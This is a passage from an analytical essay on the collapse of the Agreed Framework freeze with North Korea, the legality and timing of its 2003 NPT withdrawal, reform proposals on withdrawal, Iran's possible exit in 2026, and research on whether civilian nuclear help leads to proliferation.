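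The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) gives an almost daily account of December 2002. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would lift the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. Mohamed ElBaradei replied that the safeguards agreement still required some of them, and proposed a meeting to arrange an orderly change from monitoring the freeze to ordinary safeguards. He did not claim that North Korea had to keep the plants closed for good, but in letters later that month he asked it to leave the reactor off until the necessary safeguards equipment was in place, and to let inspectors be present when it loaded the reactor and ran the reprocessing plant.

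North Korea answered that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States. Its staff cut most of the seals at the reactor by 21 December, all those at the fuel pond on the 22nd, and those at the fuel factory and reprocessing plant over the next two days. They covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. On 27 December North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave, and two weeks later it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. As a treaty member, it could have run these plants lawfully only under inspection, which it had refused.

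### The plutonium that North Korea did not make

The benefit of the freeze depends on what North Korea would have produced without it. The next table applies Albright's formula to the eight years from late 1994 to late 2002. The lowest estimate for the small reactor assumes it would have run at about 40 per cent of capacity, as it apparently had before.

| Plutonium | Amount |
|---|---|
| In the stored fuel, available throughout | about 25 kg (17–33 kg) |
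| Not made in the 5 MWe reactor, at 40% capacity | 26 kg |
| The same, at 60% | 39 kg |
| The same, at 80% | 53 kg |

Counting only the small reactor, the freeze prevented the production of at least as much plutonium as it left in storage. Without the deal, by the end of 2002 North Korea could have separated the 25 kilograms in storage and had another 26 to 53 kilograms, enough in total for about 10 to 15 weapons.

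The larger reactors could have added far more plutonium, and the United States worried about them most. American estimates put their combined output at about 275 kilograms a year, somewhat above Albright's estimate. It is uncertain how much of this production the deal prevented. North Korea said in December 2002 that it would resume building both reactors, yet neither ever ran. Eight years of neglect may have ruined them, in which case the freeze had a lasting effect. But North Korea was in the middle of a famine and might never have finished them even without the deal.

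The stored fuel, however, gave North Korea a quick start. Within a year of ending the freeze, North Korea claimed to have reprocessed all the fuel, though *Arms Control Today* noted at the time that nobody could confirm this. Hecker and Serbin estimate that North Korea had no weapons in 2000 and enough material for four to six by 2008. The stored fuel could have supplied most of that material and the restarted reactor the rest.

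People disagree about whether North Korea had weapons before 2002. Pollack shows how the official American view shifted without any published explanation. Through the 1990s the CIA said North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons. In November 2002 it said North Korea *had* one or two weapons, and two months later it returned to the older wording. If the stronger claim was right, the Agreed Framework came too late to prevent a first weapon and could only limit how many followed.

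### Defenders and critics

Gallucci defends the deal in *Going Critical*, a book he wrote with Joel Wit, who helped implement the agreement, and Daniel Poneman, another Clinton-era official. In an extract published by the Center for American Progress, they write that North Korea made and separated no more plutonium at Yongbyon, and that dismantlement remained "a plausible if distant prospect". They call the enrichment programme "utterly incompatible" with the deal. They consider it less urgent than the plutonium but more dangerous in the long run, because a uranium bomb is easier to assemble.

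Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon after the deal collapsed, argues in *Hinge Points* that the Bush administration, by ending the deal, let North Korea reactivate its plutonium complex and build the bomb. He thinks the administration had its priorities wrong, because the enrichment plant was years from working while the stored fuel was only months from yielding plutonium. The journalist Selig Harrison, in *Did North Korea Cheat?*, similarly urges the United States to deal with the separated plutonium first and leave enrichment to the final stages.

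President Bush gave the opposing view in March 2003: "The United States honored its side of the agreement. North Korea didn't." His first sentence overstates American compliance, since the oil arrived late and the reactors were never finished. Critics' more serious objection was that North Korea never meant to complete the agreed steps. In a March 1995 report described by NTI, American intelligence predicted that North Korea would allow dismantlement only if it had secretly developed another source of bomb material. The enrichment programme looks very much like such a source.

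Critics also attacked the reactors. The *Los Angeles Times*'s *A Nuclear Dilemma* argues that they were so large that one could make enough weapons-grade plutonium for about 50 bombs in its first year or so, and that North Korea could have extracted it without much difficulty. Makhijani and colleagues answer that the existing reprocessing plant could not have handled this fuel without costly changes that inspectors would notice. The deal also required full compliance before any nuclear parts arrived. These protections would have helped while North Korea stayed in the NPT, but the critics' worry would have been much harder to answer if it had withdrawn with the new reactors running.

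Lawrence, in *International Security*, observes that American analysts have often dismissed the deal as appeasement that was bound to fail, and that this verdict shaped later policy towards North Korea and Iran. The plutonium figures are evidence against that verdict. The deal stopped a reactor for eight years, with inspectors present throughout, which threats and resolutions had not done.

Cutting off the oil is harder to defend than confronting North Korea. Under the agreed text, the oil compensated North Korea for the energy it lost through the freeze, so ending deliveries gave it a ready reason to restart the plants. The reactors were the reward for full compliance and dismantlement, and KEDO kept building them for another year. Suspending the reactors while continuing the oil deliveries would have penalised the enrichment programme and still compensated North Korea for the plutonium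 freeze.

That course had drawbacks too. Other governments might have concluded that a state could cheat and keep its benefits, and Congress might have refused to fund it. Pollack thinks North Korea might have restarted its plants anyway, and notes that the speed of its actions in December suggested careful planning. Still, the United States had no other means ready to control the stored fuel. It was about to fight in Iraq, and its planners saw no military option in Korea that would reliably eliminate the programme.

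### Why the option outlasted the deal

North Korea received oil from the first months but did not have to make its most important concessions until the end. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes this sequence as a freeze, then inspection, then dismantlement. The later stages depended on progress in building the new reactors, so every construction delay let North Korea keep its plants and fuel longer.

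Each side had a reason for this arrangement. North Korea's plants were its main leverage, so dismantling them in return for reactors that might never come would have been foolish from its point of view. The United States would not deliver nuclear parts to a country whose past nuclear activity it had not verified. But a state keeps most of its latent capability whenever such a deal stops partway, and this one stopped after eight years, while still in its first half.

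Removing the used fuel earlier might have mattered most. If the cans had left North Korea in 1998, soon after the contractor had filled nearly all of them, North Korea would have had to run its reactor again after the freeze ended before it had anything substantial to reprocess. At 3.3 to 4.9 kilograms of plutonium a year, making 5 kilograms would have taken between one year and a year and a half, and reprocessing would have added some months. Other governments would have had that much longer to respond. North Korea would surely have demanded a lot in return for giving up the fuel so early, and some country would have had to take the fuel.

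The Bush administration reached a new agreement with North Korea in early 2007, a few months after the North's first nuclear test. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice defended it partly by saying that the initial aid to North Korea was "modest", according to the *Los Angeles Times*'s *N. Korea pact marks major shift for Bush*. She also expected more leverage because China and three other governments were taking part in the talks. Smaller initial payments limit the other side's losses if a deal fails, but what the state can build afterwards still depends on how much material and equipment it has already given up.

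## Whether the 2003 withdrawal was lawful, and what could have answered it

When North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, it claimed that Article X gave it the right to withdraw and that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Other governments and many lawyers doubted one or both claims. Whether these claims were valid determines what obligations North Korea still had to the treaty's other members while it restarted its nuclear plants, and whether anyone had legal grounds to stop it.

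### Which day North Korea left

North Korea argued that only one day remained on the withdrawal notice it had suspended in June 1993, so it declared itself free of the treaty on 11 January 2003. Its best evidence is the wording it chose in 1993, when it agreed after talks with the United States to "suspend the effectuation" of its withdrawal, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*. It did not say that it had cancelled the notice, and other governments tolerated that wording for more than nine years.

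On a second view, the January announcement was a new notice of withdrawal, and the notice period ended on 10 April 2003. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that this was the general view at the time, although the three governments that keep the treaty's official records (the United States, Russia and Britain) issued no statement on the matter.

A third view is that North Korea never validly left, because its reasons did not meet the treaty's standard. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, find the reasons inadequate in both 1993 and 2003. The leaders of the G8, a group of large industrial countries that then included Russia, seemed to favor this view in July 2005, when they called on North Korea to return to "full compliance with the NPT". That request would make little sense if they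 thought North Korea was no longer a member.

North Korea's one-day argument is the weakest of the three. The notice period gives members of the Security Council time to consult, gather information and negotiate a response. If a state could suspend its notice on the last day and revive it at will, it could give notice once, in quiet times, and then keep a permanent right to withdraw overnight. Under this argument, North Korea must also rely on its 1993 reasons, the "Team Spirit" military exercise and the alleged bias of the inspectors. Its newer complaints, that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was targeting it for a pre-emptive strike, would require a new three-month notice.

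The date the withdrawal took effect determines which of North Korea's actions its treaty obligations covered. On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in further non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. If the withdrawal took effect on 11 January, the Board could fault North Korea only for what it had done up to that day. If it took effect on 10 April, North Korea was still bound when it restarted its reactor and, according to reports at the time, began moving used fuel to the reprocessing plant.

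### Who judges the reasons

Lawyers call a clause self-judging when the state that relies on it also decides whether its conditions hold. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, deny that Article X is self-judging and base much of their case on its drafting.

The wording of the NPT's withdrawal clause comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Britain and the United States brought to Moscow a draft that listed acceptable reasons for leaving, such as a breach by another member or a nuclear test by a country outside the treaty. The draft also allowed a state that wanted to leave to ask for a conference of all members to assess the situation. The American negotiators needed an exit because some senators might insist on resuming tests if China, which was not expected to join, began testing. The Soviet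 foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any country could drop obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he did not want the text to hint at China. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events" and dropped the list and the conference.

American and Soviet negotiators reused this clause in the NPT with two additions. A departing state had to notify the Security Council as well as the other parties to the treaty, and to state the events it regarded as jeopardising its supreme interests. Brazil objected in February 1968 that the UN Charter makes the Council responsible for keeping the peace but gives it no part in "the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty". Romania raised a similar point. The American delegate replied that it was important that a situation that could affect international peace be "discussed in the Security Council". In March the Soviet delegate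 added that the Council would do its work better if it received the reasons directly from the departing state.

Bunn and Timerbaev infer from this that the Council may weigh the reasons and delay or prevent a withdrawal. The exchanges support a narrower conclusion, because both delegates spoke of informing the Council and of discussion there, but neither said that a withdrawal would be void if the Council found the reasons poor. Bunn and Timerbaev also quote Egypt's view that leaving should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power" as an example of support for the draft. But their footnote dates the remark to March 1966, and Bunn and Rhinelander date the drafting of the clause to 1967. The remark is therefore evidence of what Egypt wanted from a withdrawal clause, but it is little evidence of how delegates understood the clause that was later drafted.

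The American lawyer Joyner (2012) argues in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that the treaty's text lets the departing state judge for itself whether it has grounds to leave. A member may leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its interests, and its notice must describe the events that "it regards" as having done so. Joyner accepts one limit, the general duty to carry out treaties in good faith, which rules out pretexts. In his view, other governments and the Council may criticise the decision but cannot overrule it.

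He also cites as precedent the United States' withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences, under an almost identical clause. President Bush said the treaty stopped his country from developing defences it needed, but he named no specific extraordinary event. Neither Russia nor anyone else challenged the legality of the withdrawal. Bunn and Timerbaev reply that the ABM Treaty had only two parties and did not require notice to the Security Council. The distinction is fair, but the ABM Treaty did require a statement of extraordinary events, so a duty to give reasons does not in itself imply that anyone will review them.

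The United States changed its position on withdrawal. In 1968 it wanted the Security Council to discuss withdrawals. At the treaty's 2005 review conference it called leaving a "sovereign right", which Bunn and Timerbaev consider inconsistent with what it had said as a negotiator. In 2007 it conceded in a working paper that the NPT "conveys no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect", even if other countries think the reasons frivolous. The United States had recently used another treaty's withdrawal clause itself, so it had an interest in reading the NPT's clause generously.

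North Korea's reasons were weak by any objective standard. Bunn and Timerbaev observe that American and South Korean forces had held many exercises before 1993 without provoking a withdrawal. Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, argued in 2008 that the state of war in Korea and the American nuclear arsenal were not new extraordinary events, because both existed when North Korea joined in 1985. The complaints of 2003 were stronger, because a threat of nuclear attack plainly concerns the treaty's subject. North Korea also gave a false assurance that it had "no intention of making nuclear weapons", but Article X requires a departing state to give the events behind its decision, not its plans.

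On balance, Joyner reads the treaty better, and the most convincing effective date for the withdrawal is 10 April 2003. Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer whose study Joyner follows, reaches the same date. Asada argues that a notice remains valid despite faults such as leaving out recipients or saying too little about the events behind it. He compares these requirements to the duty to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States usually ignore that duty, and nobody concludes that they have lost the right to defend themselves.

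The Security Council's authority to act against threats to the peace comes from the UN Charter, and Bunn and Rhinelander note that it does not expire with the notice period. The Council can accept that a state has left the NPT and still order it not to build nuclear weapons. The leaders of the Council's member states declared in 1992 that the spread of such weapons threatens international peace. Governments could therefore act in 2003 without first winning the argument over Article X.

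### Duties that ended and duties that remained

North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement ended when it left the treaty, so the IAEA lost its right under that agreement to inspect the plants or demand accounts of the plutonium. But North Korea also had a 1977 safeguards agreement of an older type, which covers named facilities instead of a whole country and, according to Goldschmidt, does not lapse when a state leaves the NPT. The IAEA could therefore argue that it still had rights over the Soviet research reactor, but that reactor had yielded only grams of plutonium, and the agency had no such agreement for the more important reactor and reprocessing plant.

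Leaving a treaty does not erase earlier breaches. Joyner, who defends a broad right to leave, accepts that a former member is still responsible for violations it committed as a member. North Korea therefore remained responsible for blocking inspections from 1993 and for expelling the inspectors in December 2002. Ordinary international law required it to remedy these breaches by opening the waste sites and accounting for the missing plutonium. But no court could try the case without North Korea's consent, which left the matter with the Security Council.

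### What the Security Council did

Before the April date, experts from the Council's five permanent members spent several weeks discussing the case, and China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement. On 8 April China held up a statement criticising North Korea because, it said, the statement would "complicate" diplomacy. The Council met behind closed doors on 9 April, the day before the withdrawal is commonly held to have taken effect. Its president, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser of Mexico, told reporters afterwards that members had "expressed their concern" and would follow developments. Bunn and Rhinelander write that the Council did nothing, which is only a slight exaggeration.

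Du Preez and Potter give several reasons why the Security Council did not act. The Council was bitterly divided over the war in Iraq, which had begun three weeks earlier. North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. Pakistan, which held a seat on the Council, was a severe critic of the NPT and had reportedly traded missile and enrichment technology with North Korea. Even the United States, which had helped put the case on the agenda, did not press for action.

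Short of sanctions, the Council could have ordered North Korea to keep to the treaty while the Council considered its reasons for withdrawing. Bunn and Rhinelander complain that China blocked even this. Such an order would have covered the used fuel at Yongbyon. North Korea would probably have ignored it, as it ignored the Council's request in 1993, but the Council would have had a binding order to enforce in 2003 instead of 2006, when North Korea already had the bomb.

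China preferred negotiation, and in August 2003 the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States began the Six-Party Talks. Their one apparent success came in September 2005, when North Korea, seven months after announcing that it had nuclear weapons, promised to give them up and return to the NPT. The United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking, and the other parties agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". North Korea and the United States disagreed almost at once about when that would be. The United States also took action against a bank in Macau that held North Korean money, and North Korea refused to disarm while the funds stayed frozen.

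After the nuclear test of October 2006, the Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the Charter, which makes its decisions binding. The Council imposed the sanctions that Goldschmidt found too mild, demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, and ordered it to give up its weapons and meet the obligations of NPT members. The Council thus imposed the treaty's duties through the Charter without deciding whether North Korea had validly left. It could have done the same in 2003 if its permanent members had agreed.

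### The programme since the exit

The sanctions did not end the programme, but negotiations interrupted it again. In 2007 North Korea shut down its plants at Yongbyon and began to dismantle them under IAEA verification, in return for fuel oil and the release of its frozen funds. The deal failed because of doubts about North Korea's declaration of its nuclear material and suspicions that it had helped Syria. In 2009 North Korea launched a rocket, expelled the inspectors again and tested a second weapon. The Security Council responded with more sanctions in Resolution 1874.

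No IAEA inspector has worked in the country since. The agency now relies on satellite images and open sources, including photographs published by North Korean media. In a report dated 28 August 2026, it identified a second uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon by matching photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit in June with satellite images taken during the building's construction. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes a two-storey building with room for up to 28 cascades, groups of centrifuges connected so that each stage enriches the uranium further. An annex to another enrichment plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, appears to have started operating in January.

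Construction has continued since then. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its Board on 18 November that North Korea had begun a further extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon in mid-September. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the exterior was finished by late October, which does not show whether the extension contains centrifuges, or how many. UA.News' *North Korea is expanding its uranium enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the old 5 MWe reactor is probably still running and that a light-water reactor has been running since April. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was operating four enrichment plants every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

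The IAEA describes these activities as violations of Security Council resolutions. North Korea's mission in Vienna replied in September 2025 that the agency had no right to interfere with a nuclear-armed state "which exists outside the NPT". The resolutions bind North Korea as a member of the United Nations, whether or not it is outside the NPT. But they have not secured access for the agency, which has been unable to measure any of North Korea's nuclear material since 2009.

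### Why treaty conferences left the question open

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty. North Korea did not attend the 2005 conference, the first after its withdrawal, and the chair put its nameplate aside rather than formally dropping it from the list. UN documents at the time still listed it among the parties, with a note that its status was uncertain.

The International Peace Institute gives several reasons for this vagueness. If North Korea returned to the treaty, there would be no official record of a withdrawal for other states to cite as a precedent. Members that accepted the withdrawal would have had either to do nothing, which would suggest that a state may build the basis of a weapons programme and then leave, or to punish North Korea for using a right that the treaty grants. Accepting the withdrawal would also have created a new kind of nuclear-armed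 state, one that had promised not to acquire the bomb and then acquired it.

This silence also had drawbacks. Because the members never accepted the exit, North Korea could offer to return to the treaty as part of a bargain, as it did in 2005. And a government considering withdrawal could not tell from the treaty's conferences what would follow. The Swedish arms control specialist Ahlström raised this concern early, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*. He was not persuaded by the reasons that North Korea in 2003 and the United States in 2002 gave for leaving their respective treaties, and he noted that neither country had suffered for it. He thought this might make it easier for the next country to withdraw.

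### Automatic review by the Security Council

Mohamed ElBaradei, as head of the IAEA, proposed that any notice of withdrawal should lead to an automatic review by the Security Council. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general recommended that a notice also prompt immediate verification that the departing state had complied with the treaty. In 2005 the United States urged that the Council meet promptly after any notice, while insisting that states had a sovereign right to leave.

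China and Russia resisted the Council's involvement in the North Korean case because they preferred talks. Russia told the 2005 conference that it favoured political measures to make states more responsible about leaving, but that these "should not lead to a revision" of the treaty. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement resist any measure that makes leaving harder.

A compulsory meeting would not have changed much in 2003, because the Council did meet but did not agree. Goldschmidt tries to address this by having the Council resolve in advance that any notice of withdrawal from the NPT is a threat to peace. The five permanent members would add a non-binding statement that none of them intends to cast a lone veto against sanctions on the departing state.

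In the 1993 North Korean crisis, China seems to have stood alone among the permanent members, so such a pledge would have put it under real pressure. The pledge would not have applied in 2003, when both China and Russia objected. It would also treat every withdrawal alike, including one by a state with good reasons and a clean record. The European Union was more cautious and proposed saying only that a withdrawal could "in a given case" threaten peace.

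Germany proposed a related rule that a state in non-compliance with the treaty may not withdraw from it. Bunn and Rhinelander support the rule, which would have covered North Korea because the IAEA's Board had found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in 1993. But Article X offers little basis for the rule, so members would probably have to amend the treaty to adopt it. The rule also would not keep inspectors in a country that wants them out. North Korea expelled them while it was undisputedly still a member.

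### Safeguards that survive withdrawal

The European Union also proposed in 2005 that all nuclear material, equipment and plants that a member develops for peaceful purposes should stay under safeguards after the member leaves the treaty. A group of experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities wanted safeguards to continue on everything a withdrawing country has on the day it leaves. Australia and New Zealand argued more generally that members should not be able to escape their commitments by withdrawing.

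In 2009 the Council took a small step in this direction with Resolution 1887, which urged exporting countries to require that safeguards continue on the equipment they supply, and on material made with it, even if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement. Goldschmidt points out that the resolution is not binding and does not cover plants that a country builds for itself. The rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, depend on a government that has just expelled the IAEA negotiating a new agreement with it, which he considers unrealistic.

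His own solution is to require a country to accept the older type of safeguards agreement, which does not end with NPT membership, before it receives any enrichment or reprocessing technology. In March 2014 he privately urged American officials to ask this of Iran for each of its nuclear plants, but the 2015 nuclear deal did not include it.

Exporters can impose this condition on new buyers without amending the treaty. It is harder to apply to states that already have such plants or can build them at home, because they would have to accept it voluntarily. Surviving safeguards would have changed North Korea's legal obligations more than its behavior. The cameras would still have been turned to the wall, but using the stored fuel for weapons would have broken a treaty in force, and other governments could have said so without arguing over Article X.

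### Return or shutdown of plant acquired as a member

France suggested in 2004 that a departing state should return the nuclear materials, facilities and technologies it had acquired from others while it was a member. Japan wanted suppliers to write into their contracts a right to demand the return or "neutralization" of what they had sold. These proposals are appealing because a state that abandoned its promise would not keep what it had received in exchange.

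The idea fits North Korea poorly because most of its foreign help came before the NPT existed and it built the later plants largely by itself. The table shows how three of the proposals would apply to what North Korea held in 2003, based on the construction dates given earlier.

| Held in 2003 | Return foreign supplies (France) | No weapons use of what a member acquired (Stanford–Princeton) | Peaceful use only for everything (European Union) |
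|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet research reactor, from the 1960s | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 5 MWe reactor, nearly finished in 1985 | Not covered | Arguable | Covered |
| Radiochemical Laboratory, begun about 1987 | Imported parts only | Covered | Covered |
| Plutonium in the used fuel | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

France's rule would have applied to some steel tanks and leaded glass. The other two would have applied to the plutonium, but both depend on enforcement against a state that no longer admits inspectors. Germany wanted the restriction to extend to know-how, which a government cannot send back.

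The International Peace Institute raises the same doubt about home-built plants. It adds that most governments are afraid to reopen the treaty for any amendment, because others might then demand other changes and the whole agreement could collapse. The remaining option is a joint declaration by a review conference, which needs unanimous approval. The 2005 conference could not agree on any substantive conclusions, so it adopted none of these proposals.

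### The 2026 conference and Iran's threat to leave

The most recent review conference, in New York in April and May 2026, also ended without an agreed final document. It was the third failure in a row, and the last such document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the final draft because it lacked consensus.

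The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear plants. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The draft had by then dropped nearly all mention of North Korea. The last version AFP saw expressed no concern about North Korea's nuclear programme and did not mention denuclearising the Korean peninsula, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

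Iran is now the most likely second case of withdrawal. The United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and American and Israeli airstrikes on 28 February 2026 began a war. Iran had enriched uranium to near weapons grade while insisting that its purpose was civilian, and it has not let inspectors into the bombed sites, as WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports.

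In September 2026 members of Iran's parliament submitted a withdrawal bill to its presiding board, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The Russian-language news site Vestnik Kavkaza counts nine such bills in *Выход из ДНЯО вынесен на обсуждение парламента Ирана*. It quotes Mojtaba Zolnouri, a member of parliament, who says that inspectors' findings help Iran's enemies choose targets, and that Iran carries out its duties under the treaty without enjoying its rights. In mid-November another member called withdrawal a national demand, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

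Iran's government has not gone that far. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that parliament would urgently pass a withdrawal law once the country's leadership decided to leave the treaty, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said that Iran had made no such decision and would meet its obligations while it remained a member, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*.

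If Iran gives notice, it will have a much better case under Article X than North Korea had. North Korea complained of a military exercise and a threat, whereas Iran can point to the bombing of plants under IAEA safeguards by a nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the same treaty. Even on Bunn and Timerbaev's stricter reading, that looks like an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject. Germany's proposal would still bar Iran from leaving, because the IAEA's Board has found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, but the treaty's members never adopted the proposal. Other governments would have three months to respond. The notice would also go to the UN Security Council, where the United States, whose attacks Iran would cite as its reason for leaving, has a veto.

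## How far one withdrawal supports a general rule

North Korea proved that a member of the NPT can leave with its plants and plutonium and then build a bomb. It is much harder to say how often other members would do the same, because only one of the about 190 states that joined the treaty has left. If withdrawals happened at random and at a steady rate, one in 56 years would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with an average rate anywhere between one every ten years and one every 2,200 years.

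Most of the 190 members are also poor evidence about the loophole argument, since they have never had a plant that could make bomb material. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) uses a dataset by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach that includes 21 countries with enrichment or reprocessing facilities but no nuclear weapons. None of them has withdrawn from the treaty, but 21 is a small number. If each had a 13 per cent chance of leaving, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all of them stayed.

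People who argue about the right to peaceful use often fail to distinguish three claims: that it makes a latent capability possible, that it makes weapons more likely, and that it makes withdrawal more likely. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. Japan has had the capability for decades without building a weapon, and India built weapons without ever joining the treaty, so it could not withdraw.

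### Whether the right makes capability possible

This claim has the best support, because the treaty lets members build enrichment and reprocessing plants, and a civilian power programme gives them a reason to do so. Of the 21 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 15 had nuclear energy programmes.

The other six did not. A state can also acquire the capability in secret. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills can build centrifuges by itself. The country needs no reactor, and a centrifuge plant gives off almost no signs that outsiders could detect. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so unnoticed. The right therefore matters mainly because it lets a treaty member work openly and buy foreign equipment. North Korea, which built its main reactor largely alone, benefited less from this than most.

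Suppliers have also limited the right in practice. In the 1970s the United States opposed planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. All the buyers said they needed the technology for nuclear energy, and Iran and South Korea were members of the treaty. According to Miller, the United States at least partly succeeded in every case in stopping the sale or tightening the safeguards.

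### Whether civilian help makes weapons more likely

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), the best-known study to find a danger in civilian nuclear help, uses more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The finding covers help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

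In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Fuhrmann argues that governments give nuclear help to strengthen alliances, weaken adversaries or secure oil, and that they inadvertently spread weapons by doing so. The Rising Powers Initiative lists the book's main cases as American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet help to Libya from 1975 to 1986, French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981, and American cooperation with India from 2001 to 2008. American help to Iran began thirteen years before the NPT took effect, and India has never joined it, so the treaty can explain at most part of this assistance.

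In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied technical aid from the IAEA. According to Miller's summary, states that received the agency's help with the fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. This finding bears more directly on the treaty, because Article IV encourages such aid.

*Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article and appeared in the same journal. Kroenig had already drawn attention to a narrower kind of help. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) analyses "sensitive" transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs, which Kroenig's research links to the spread of weapons. If these transfers are the main danger, the loophole argument applies to enrichment and reprocessing and has much less force against ordinary power reactors.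 But the category includes both help that the treaty permits, such as a safeguarded reprocessing plant, and help with a bomb, which the treaty forbids members to receive.

Miller asks whether countries with nuclear energy programmes have been more likely to seek weapons. The study covers each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 and uses political scientist Christopher Way's list of when countries began pursuing a bomb. A country counts as pursuing one only if it took a serious step, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing equipment useful only for weapons. Readers can work out the number of programmes from the annual probabilities Miller reports.

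| What counts as an energy programme | Weapons programmes started with one | Started without one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 1 in 592 country-years (0.17%) | 14 in 5,606 (0.25%) |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 4 in 780 (0.51%) | 11 in 5,418 (0.20%) |

On the broader definition, countries with energy programmes were more than twice as likely as those without to start seeking a bomb in any given year. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to build power reactors and more likely to be able to make weapons, so Miller adjusts for wealth and industry. The odds for countries with energy programmes are then only 40 per cent higher, and the difference is far from statistically significant. Countries with a basic industrial capacity have about seven times the odds of those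 without it. In most of Miller's other models, countries with energy programmes have slightly lower odds of seeking a bomb.

With only 15 weapons programme starts, each case can strongly affect the result. Iran is one of the four in the second row, although work on its power reactor had already stopped when its weapons programme began. Without Iran, even the weak evidence of an effect in Miller's simplest model disappears.

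North Korea's classification also affects Miller's comparison of success rates. Of nine countries that sought weapons alongside an energy programme, four got them. Of eight without an energy programme, three did, and Miller counts North Korea among those three. Miller's reasons include North Korea's late declaration of its reactors to the IAEA and satellite pictures from the early 2000s that showed no power lines connected to them. Counting North Korea as having an energy programme changes the figures to five of ten and two of seven, which looks more like the pattern Fuhrmann describes. Other lists of weapons programmes show no clear advantage for either group, however North Korea is classified.

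Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, because they measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller suggests that large energy programmes attract more attention than training or small research projects, and that governments that run them have more to lose if foreign suppliers cut them off.

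Some evidence supports both parts of this explanation. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated progress in about 4 of the 27 assessments of countries with nuclear energy programmes, compared with 17 of the 33 assessments of countries without them. The assessments of countries with energy programmes were not much more accurate, however, because analysts overestimated those countries more often. Countries with energy programmes also faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years they sought weapons, compared with 9 per cent for the others.

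### Why selection makes the causal question hard

Fuhrmann explains the link between civilian help and weapons by arguing that help makes a bomb cheaper, so governments that might not otherwise have tried to build one are tempted to do so. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for training, reactors and fuel-cycle technology. It will then appear in the data as a country that received help and later started a weapons programme, even if the help did not change its intentions.

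Suppliers can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. If they refuse states they suspect of wanting weapons, most of the states they help will have little interest in weapons. Help will then look safer than it would be if every state could get it.

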